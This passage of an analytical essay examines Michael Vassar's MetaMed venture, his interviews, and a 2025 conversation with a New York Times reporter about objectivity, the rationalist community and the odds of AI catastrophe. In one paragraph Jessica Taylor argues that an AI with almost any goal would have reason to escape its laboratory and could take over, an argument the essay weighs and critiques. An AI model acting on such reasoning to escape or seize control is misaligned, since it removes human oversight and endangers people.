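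Tallinn made a more careful case in Xconomy's *The 600-Hour Data Dilemma For Healthcare*. A general practitioner who spent five minutes on each new article about primary care would need 600 hours a month, or about 20 hours a day. That implies 7,200 articles a month. Doctors don't have to read them all, because other people summarise the research.

At the launch, a Less Wrong reader who had done statistical work for hospitals objected that over 90 per cent of American academic hospitals already subscribed to UpToDate, a database in which specialists summarise the evidence on each disease and grade the treatments. The reader compared MetaMed's sample report on gout with UpToDate's advice and found the report no better. Another reader thought $5,000 was a lot to pay to hear "get checked for sleep apnea and lose weight", their summary of one of the samples. The samples probably undersold the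 service, because they were not about real clients with unusual problems. A defender replied that a database's publisher has little reason to cover very rare conditions thoroughly, whereas MetaMed would look for whatever applied to one patient. That is plausible, but it implies a much smaller market than Vassar's criticism of medicine as a whole would suggest.

### "Reason works"

According to Frank's article, Vassar had two aims for MetaMed. One was to save "lots and lots and lots of lives", starting mainly with those of wealthy people. The other, which mattered more to him, was to signal that "Reason works!" In that sense, he said, "It's not really about medicine."

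High prices did not rule this out. Many new products begin as luxuries, and Yudkowsky argued that everyone would get such a service only if somebody paid for it while it was new and expensive. Constantin told WBUR that the founders hoped eventually to help millions of people. Vassar expected the company to be able to handle more minor medical questions within about three years, partly by automating some diagnosis. But he told Pogorelc that he had looked at the business "from an economics and AI perspective", and he did not seem much concerned with whether ordinary patients or their insurers could ever pay.

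Secrecy was a bigger obstacle than price, because a demonstration only works if people can see it. A MetaMed representative commented on Yudkowsky's post that the company would publish nothing, although clients could publish whatever they liked. Vassar told VentureBeat that he was open to a conversation about sharing findings but was not in the business of "awareness raising". One reader proposed charging $3,000 for a report that MetaMed could later release and $5,000 for a private one. An arrangement like this would at least have let doctors check the work and point out mistakes, which might also have helped the patient.

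Published reports would still not have shown that clients got better. To test this, MetaMed could have given half its clients their reports at once and the other half after six months, then compared their health. The comparison would have been hard with forty clients who had different illnesses. If ten of the twenty in the first group had improved and five of the twenty in the second, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

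No such comparison exists, and there are no known collected figures on clients' outcomes. There are a few testimonials. The psychologist Sandor Gardos told WBUR that he had seen 80 experts about a serious condition before MetaMed gave him a working diagnosis and a treatment. He was still ill, but he said nothing else had helped. Yudkowsky recommended the company because of its research into his sleep disorder, which gave him a natural day of about 24 and a half hours. These accounts are evidence that some clients valued the work. But Gardos appeared on the programme alongside a MetaMed executive, Yudkowsky was a friend of the founders, and clients who did not benefit had less reason to speak publicly.

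### Why the company failed

MetaMed had closed by April 2015. Tallinn's explanation was that the company was supposed to improve by seeing which of its recommendations worked, but never handled enough cases to do so. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why there were so few cases.

Mowshowitz blamed what customers wanted. He said MetaMed had expected people who believed information might save their lives to pay a small fraction of what it was worth to them. More than a hundred people told the company they believed it had or could get such information, but most did not buy. Those who did chose projects too small for their problems and haggled over the price. Many were then dissatisfied because the reports did not look expensive enough. One client's example of what they had hoped for was a colourful information packet that was completely out of date. MetaMed responded by putting more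 of its effort into handsome layouts and grey-haired doctors with good credentials, which raised its prices.

His view draws partly on the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that people buy much of their health care to show that they care. But the refusals have a simpler explanation. Telling an enthusiastic founder that you believe him costs nothing, and people who then keep their $5,000 may have doubted the product all along. Mowshowitz acknowledged that he was biased about whether MetaMed really had the information, and he set that question aside. A doctor who replied to him argued that medicine mostly does heal people and that MetaMed failed because it offered no significant advantage over it.

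Constantin comes closer to the doctor's view, and her account is the most useful of the three because she judged each part of the company's work separately. She thought it had attempted too many things at once under the name of personalised medicine, with far too little expertise in biology and medicine. Tailoring common treatments to a patient's genes turned out to have little application, since doctors already ran most of the tests that mattered. Automated diagnosis was impractical because people had to do so much work to frame each problem, though this was a limit of the expert systems of the time, and later language models can work from ordinary text. Patients did need help getting experimental therapies, but providing it required a network of clinical researchers that MetaMed never built.

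MetaMed's founders had expected to help patients whose doctors had failed them. Constantin's most damaging observation was that they never saw a clear case of a doctor giving an obviously wrong treatment, except where money trouble had forced a patient into substandard care. The hospital statistician on Less Wrong had predicted something similar. Most of the errors in that reader's data were failures of organisation, such as a patient left on the wrong ward or a drug that arrived late, which no research report could have prevented. MetaMed's experience suggests that Vassar's criticism of medicine was a poor guide to what his own customers needed, though it doesn't show how common bad treatment is in general, because the clients were mostly affluent people who had already seen several doctors.

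Constantin did think the company was good at finding cases where standard practice lagged behind the evidence. She gave as examples higher doses of a gout drug, brighter lamps for seasonal depression, and mirror therapy, which eases pain in a missing limb by making the patient seem to see it. She did not say which of these, if any, came from clients' reports. If she is right, the method worked at least sometimes, but each discovery helped one client and was hard to turn into a larger business. She thought MetaMed should have concentrated on rare incurable diseases, where families are highly motivated, genetic data matter more and a new drug could also help other patients.

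These explanations fit together fairly well. A company without a clear speciality had trouble showing that a report was worth $5,000, so it sold few reports and learned little from them. Mowshowitz may also be right that customers cared too much about appearances, but without data on outcomes, nobody can tell which buyers failed to recognise good research and which judged it correctly.

The closure by itself is very weak evidence about whether "reason works". A Less Wrong commenter made this point at the launch, assuming that about 95 per cent of start-ups fail and that rationality training might at best double the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent. On those assumptions, someone who was 50 per cent confident that the training had this effect should drop only to about 49 per cent after one failure, but would have risen to 67 per cent after one success. The public could therefore have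 learned something from Vassar's signal if MetaMed had flourished, though there would still have been a one-in-three chance that the company had just been lucky.

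## Public commentary on institutions and AI risk

MetaMed was one attempt to persuade people that reason works. Vassar also argued this directly in talks and interviews, and tried to explain why so few institutions seemed interested. Other people published most of these conversations, and some printed only extracts.

### Talks and interviews, 2010 to 2020

At the 2010 Singularity Summit, Vassar gave a talk on the history of science called "The Darwinian Method". A Less Wrong post, *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), lists it among the first twelve recordings to go online. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* highlighted his remark about AI that people would either be "killed by robots" or "live forever". The remark leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as AI making people richer while they still die of old age.

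By 2013 Vassar had a longer list of dangers. Frank interviewed him that June and July and published abridged extracts in January 2015. Vassar said in June that several "countdowns" were running at once. He thought postmodern ideas were undermining civilisation, while modern ones might lead to environmental destruction or nuclear war. A modern civilisation that learned to criticise itself fully might also create an AI it couldn't control. He was trying to disentangle these problems, which he thought was harder than making a billion dollars, though perhaps not as hard as founding the Roman Empire.

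The July interview took place at a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that taught reasoning skills. Vassar said that only about one person in three thousand still had a certain set of skills, apparently including argument and the ability to change one's mind. He told Frank that people at the workshop learned from what they said to each other, and that this "never happens anywhere else."

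These two claims conflict. One in three thousand would have been about 105,000 people in the United States alone, while 1,636 people worldwide answered Less Wrong's reader survey that year. Even if the community was several times larger than that, most people with the skills must have been outside it, and presumably they sometimes talked to each other. Vassar gave no source for the one-in-three-thousand figure.

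Frank pressed Vassar on his elitism. Vassar replied that the people who had kept this cultural heritage were unfortunately very unappealing to everyone else. But Frank had meant that rationalism was itself a failure of imagination. He also wrote that Vassar, Thiel and Yudkowsky took it on faith that corporate capitalism would soon bring widespread abundance. This seems unfair to Vassar, whose timelines mostly end in disaster.

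Vassar appeared on the Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 004*, released on 9 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The 46-minute episode was about what Vassar called a "passive-aggressive revolution" and the forms it might take in the United States. He and Rutt also discussed the economic response to the pandemic, the roles of bureaucracy and bad individuals in police misconduct, and whether private citizens should have rights to investigate and prosecute. Such rights would let people act where officials won't, an idea close to Vassar's older view that progress comes from small groups. The show's biography of Vassar still called him chief science officer of MetaMed, which had closed five years earlier.

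Vassar's latest substantial statement on record is a conversation on 2 October 2025 with Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the rationalists and their influence on AI companies. Zack Davis, a longtime member of the community who became a critic of it, took part and published the transcript on Less Wrong. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, joined partway through. Davis marked two cuts in the transcript, one just after Metz began to say that people anthropomorphise AI, and the other after Vassar's answer about why people deny belonging to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

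### Objectivity

Vassar said that in 2008 the Times and other respected institutions presented the world as having an objective truth, which they claimed to seek. They often failed, but they at least "gave lip service to truth". The rationalists, he said, therefore assumed that people wanted to reason well but were bad at it. They thought the remedy was to teach people how, and to convince them that the stakes were high enough for at least some people to make the effort.

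Since then, in Vassar's view, the institutions had stopped trying to find out what is true and instead sorted people into friends and enemies. They no longer cared to distinguish a lie from an error. If so, the rationalists' remedy can't work on them, because a course on probability won't help an editor who doesn't care whether a story is true. Vassar concluded that a movement like the rationalists' should look for people who still want the truth, and he thought most ordinary people did.

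That conclusion follows if the history is right, but his evidence for the history was weak. He asked the chatbot Claude to explain "the change in the lens" through which the Times saw the world in 2008 and in 2025, and was astonished by how well it answered. He assumed in the question that there was a change. Some of the answer also concerns the wrong years. Its first example is the advocacy that critics saw in Howell Raines, who ran the paper from 2001 to 2003. It also cites doubts about objectivity from Bill Keller, who was executive editor in 2008, though he may have expressed them later. A 2016 column suggesting that reporters might have to abandon their usual practices to cover Donald Trump fits Vassar's account better.

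He also said that in 2008 nothing "legitimate and credible" openly opposed objectivity. But the philosopher Richard Rorty had argued against it for decades from posts at leading universities, and the Society of Professional Journalists had dropped the word from its code of ethics in 1996. Vassar, who spoke of a "concealed" rot, might reply that such ideas were already there but hidden, though Rorty published his in well-known books.

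Davis quoted the journalist Matt Yglesias, who wrote in 2022 that the Times had decided to cover technology companies in a highly oppositional way. Metz answered that Yglesias hadn't been there and didn't necessarily know, and that newspapers have always had to choose what to cover. Vassar thought this missed the point, because objectivity had always meant comparing the evidence for different claims, not paying attention to everything. A paper can compare evidence on whichever stories it picks. He was right, but the same point limits what the Yglesias quotation can prove. Hostile coverage can be accurate, so a decision to be tougher on technology companies is evidence of a change in tone and perhaps in fairness, but it doesn't show that the paper stopped believing in facts.

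Metz's behaviour is some evidence against Vassar. When Davis accused him of misrepresenting a source, Metz said he had told her exactly what he would write and she had confirmed it. Only someone who accepts that a report should be accurate would defend himself that way. Metz later said, "I believe in the truth. I believe in objectivity."

Vassar did not take such statements at face value. He complained that Metz kept saying "got it" to avoid showing that he had understood anything, and he wanted chatbots to act as a neutral third party that could spell out what everyone already knew. When Metz said that many people would dispute that there is such a thing as truth, Vassar answered that "there are children and there are liars". This makes his theory very hard to test, because no reporter could count against it if those who reject objectivity confirm it and those who profess objectivity are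 only pretending.

He allowed at least one exception, a recent book about murders and other crimes among special forces soldiers, which he thought weighed motives and evidence in the old way. A more modest version of his argument doesn't depend on knowing what anyone privately thinks. An outsider can hold an institution that professes objectivity to that standard and demand a correction. If the institution stops professing it, the outsider has less to appeal to, even if the number of errors stays the same.

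### Whether the rationalists stopped thinking

Vassar thought the same thing had happened to the rationalist community. When Metz asked why it had stopped thinking, Vassar said, "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable."

The community had become more respectable since Vassar's time as president, when the institute had trouble producing peer-reviewed papers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), published two weeks before the conversation, argues that the race to build superhuman AI will end in human extinction unless people change course. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it on their lists of the year's best books.

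Vassar argued that nobody was thinking, because if anyone were, nobody would build dangerous AI or need a book to warn them against it. But people who reason well individually can still produce a bad result together, as when a company understands the danger but builds the system anyway because it expects a less careful rival to build it otherwise.

Davis complained that Less Wrong's moderators had just banned a commenter he considered one of the site's sharpest, largely because of the tone of the commenter's questions. Davis also said that many people, including Yudkowsky, now thought it naive to expect them to explain contradictions between their old and new statements. Taylor said that some members, as supporters of a campaign to stop AI, were promoting the book when they should have been asking which parts of it were right.

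But Taylor also gave a counterexample. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go very quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, and when someone pointed out that this hadn't happened, he said he had been wrong. Harsh criticism also still appears on Less Wrong. The top-scoring comment in *TsviBT's Shortform* (TsviBT, 2024) says that the field of AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, never understood one of its central problems. Davis's transcript, which attacks the moderators, is on the same site.

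The timing is also a problem for Vassar's argument. Taylor thought the community was worse in 2025 than in 2016, but she remembered people around MIRI in 2016 and 2017 talking about modifying their minds for a mission that almost nobody else could carry out. If that was bad thinking, it came well before the bestseller lists. The community may well have become less tolerant of blunt questions, but a few insiders' impressions and one ban aren't enough to show that it did, let alone that respectability was the cause.

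### What obviousness proves

Vassar agreed with the book's main conclusion. He told Metz that the danger of AI was the "global max of obvious to intuition and also obvious to analysis", and that people had seen it since the ancient Greek story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Mary Shelley saw it when she wrote *Frankenstein*, and so did the Czech writer who introduced the word "robot". He said that he and Yudkowsky had found that taxi drivers and people in shops understood it more readily than educated elites. This is quite a change from 2013, when he thought the skills that mattered survived in one person in three thousand.

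The stories show that the danger is easy to imagine. They are weaker evidence that it is real, because a story needs something to go wrong if it is to last, as in the two-thousand-year-old tale of the broom that fetched too much water.

"Obvious things can be false", Vassar said, giving materialism, the view that everything is physical, as an example. He was puzzled that people acted as if the danger were unreal without explaining why. At most, then, the obviousness of the danger means that anyone who dismisses it should give a reason. That is a reasonable demand, but many people have tried to meet it. Some argue, for instance, that engineers will find and fix problems gradually, or that no single system will get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. These answers may be wrong, but finding out requires the sort of detailed argument that Vassar said was impossible. In his view, nobody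 can explain why something is obvious before you think it through.

Taylor did try to explain, using the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI escapes from its creator. She argued that an AI with almost any goal, even a perfectly moral one, could do more towards it outside the laboratory than inside, so it would have a reason to escape. She added that developers tend to keep the methods that produce AI with larger effects, and that an AI with large enough effects would take over. This is a real argument with steps that a critic can attack, such as the assumption that developers won't learn to control such systems before they become that powerful.

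A ten-year-old can see that a machine cleverer than its makers might be dangerous. Intuition helps least in judging whether its makers will fail to make it safe, because that depends on future research and politics, about which children have no special insight. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, began its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called it "obvious" that humanity would not solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently thought their case needed more than intuition, because they published extensive online answers to objections alongside the book.

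Vassar said that Yudkowsky was the one who applied the argument to the machines of 2025, and that he had believed it long before they existed. He said the AI that might kill Metz was one that neither he nor Metz knew about. At another point he said that AI was not the really important question, because AI of that kind was still hypothetical, while people who had given up on objectivity were real and might kill him. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the chance of AI killing everyone was "essentially certainty", unless he thought that people had to recover their respect for truth before they could do anything about AI.

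### The falling brick

Metz objected that the danger was only a possibility. He said a brick could fall on his head when he left home, but that didn't keep him indoors. Vassar replied that the probabilities were obviously different. Metz then asked how likely AI was to kill him that day, and Vassar said the chance was "far, far higher" than for the brick.

Taylor suggested a rough calculation that assumes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, will arrive in the next 100 years, with every day equally likely. The chance that it arrives today is then about 1 in 36,500. Multiplying this by the chance that a superintelligence kills people, which Taylor called "arguably high", gives the chance that AI kills Metz today. If that second chance is one half, the result is about 1 in 73,000. Vassar said the risk from a car was much lower, and on these assumptions he was right. About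 40,000 of the 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year, a risk of roughly 1 in 3 million per day.

Taylor admitted that the even spread was "not exactly right", and the answer depends heavily on it:

| When superintelligence arrives | Chance it arrives today | Chance it kills today, if half of such AIs kill at once |
|---|---|---|
| Any day in the next 10 years | 1 in 3,650 | 1 in 7,300 |
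| Any day in the next 100 years | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 73,000 |
| Any day in the next 1,000 years | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 730,000 |
| Not within the next 5 years | 0 | 0 |

Spreading the probability evenly over a century gives a 1 in 100 chance of superintelligence in the first year. But people in October 2025 knew something about the AI of the time, and Vassar himself did not think it was the dangerous kind. A dangerous AI would have had to come from a project nobody had heard of, and Davis thought such a secret laboratory was fairly improbable. If the chance of one succeeding within the year was 1 in 10,000, the chance of its AI killing Metz that day was about 1 in 7 million, less than the risk from a car. The calculation also assumes that the AI kills on the day it arrives. An AI that did not exist yet and needed a month to prepare could not have killed Metz that day.

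Metz also objected that bricks exist, while this AI might not. Davis and Vassar answered that the particular brick about to fall on him was hypothetical too. They were right that the same rules of probability apply to both. But there are records of how often falling objects kill people and none for superintelligence, so the figure for AI is an explicit guess based entirely on the assumptions.

The choice of a single day also made the danger look smaller than it would be on Taylor's assumptions, which put the chance that AI kills everyone at some point in the century at one half. Any prevention would also have to come before that day. Metz then asked why anyone would spend their life trying to prevent something so improbable. Davis replied that he and the others did not think the probability was low. Vassar said that nobody thought it was low, which is false, since many AI researchers put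 it at a few per cent or less.

### Predictions and credit

In the July 2013 interview, Vassar predicted a "fairly total cultural transition" between about 2020 and 2035. He expected older people to become too old, too poor and too technologically outdated to stay in charge, and the old institutions to break down or be handed over. Nearly seven of those years have passed. Parts of the prediction were almost certain to come true, because the young always replace the old. His claim that the change would be almost total could more easily be wrong, and so far it looks doubtful. Even the Times, which Vassar regards as having lost its purpose, was in far better financial health in 2025 than in 2008, according to the answer he read aloud from Claude. AI could still bring such a transition by 2035, but Vassar did not say in the interview that AI would be the cause.

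That same evening he told Frank it was "kind of reasonable" to hope that MetaMed could make the largest convertible-debt offering in history. Convertible debt is a loan that lenders can turn into shares. MetaMed closed within two years of the conversation.

In 2025 Vassar said that the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of the singularity, had once seemed ridiculous but had now been "incredibly vindicated". This is fair praise for the most important forecast here, Kurzweil's long-standing claim that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, which seemed absurd to many experts when he first made it and looks quite reasonable now. It is too generous to his record as a whole. He also expected people to produce most of their text by speech recognition by 2009, which they did not, and his date for the singularity itself is 2045.

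Vassar's explanation for why Yudkowsky had nonetheless become more famous than Kurzweil was that "the beta on doomerism is greater than the alpha on correct prediction". In finance, beta is what an investor gains when the whole market rises, and alpha is what skill adds. Vassar meant that Yudkowsky had benefited more from a growing demand for warnings of doom than Kurzweil had from being right. In an email to Metz that August, Davis had explained it differently, saying that Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason was credible to people who already knew science and technology, while Kurzweil's promises of immortality were easier to dismiss as religion. Davis's explanation better fits the early years, when Yudkowsky was already building a following even though there was little demand for warnings about AI.

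Vassar also claimed credit for effective altruism. "We created the EA community", he said, because in his view the movement amounts to being rational about philanthropy. Metz pointed out that the philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord usually get the credit. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview recorded in February 2026, likewise calls MacAskill a founding figure. Vassar replied that Ord belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, which he said had always been concerned mainly with existential risk from AI. But he also said that the group was older than the rationalist movement and that Bostrom had made most of Yudkowsky's points three or four years before Yudkowsky did. If so, Ord's membership is at least as much evidence that Oxford influenced the rationalists as that the rationalists influenced Oxford.

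Vassar's definition doesn't support his claim either. If effective altruism is only rational giving, GiveWell was doing it in 2007, before Less Wrong existed. But the rationalists did supply many of the movement's early members and much of its interest in AI, so Vassar could fairly have said that they helped to create it.

The last of his testable claims is second-hand. In the August email, Davis wrote that Vassar had told him, "if I recall correctly", that METR's work on time horizons was "probably bogus". METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. Vassar reasoned that if AI agents could really do such long tasks, they would have more impressive commercial uses.

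This was sensible to check, but the lack of commercial uses in mid-2025 had other explanations. Companies take time to adopt new tools, and an agent that succeeds half the time is of limited use. If a job has five such tasks in a row and each must succeed, the agent will finish the job about 3 per cent of the time. By late 2026 commercial uses had appeared. Agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR's figures could still be inaccurate, but Vassar's reason for doubting them no longer holds.
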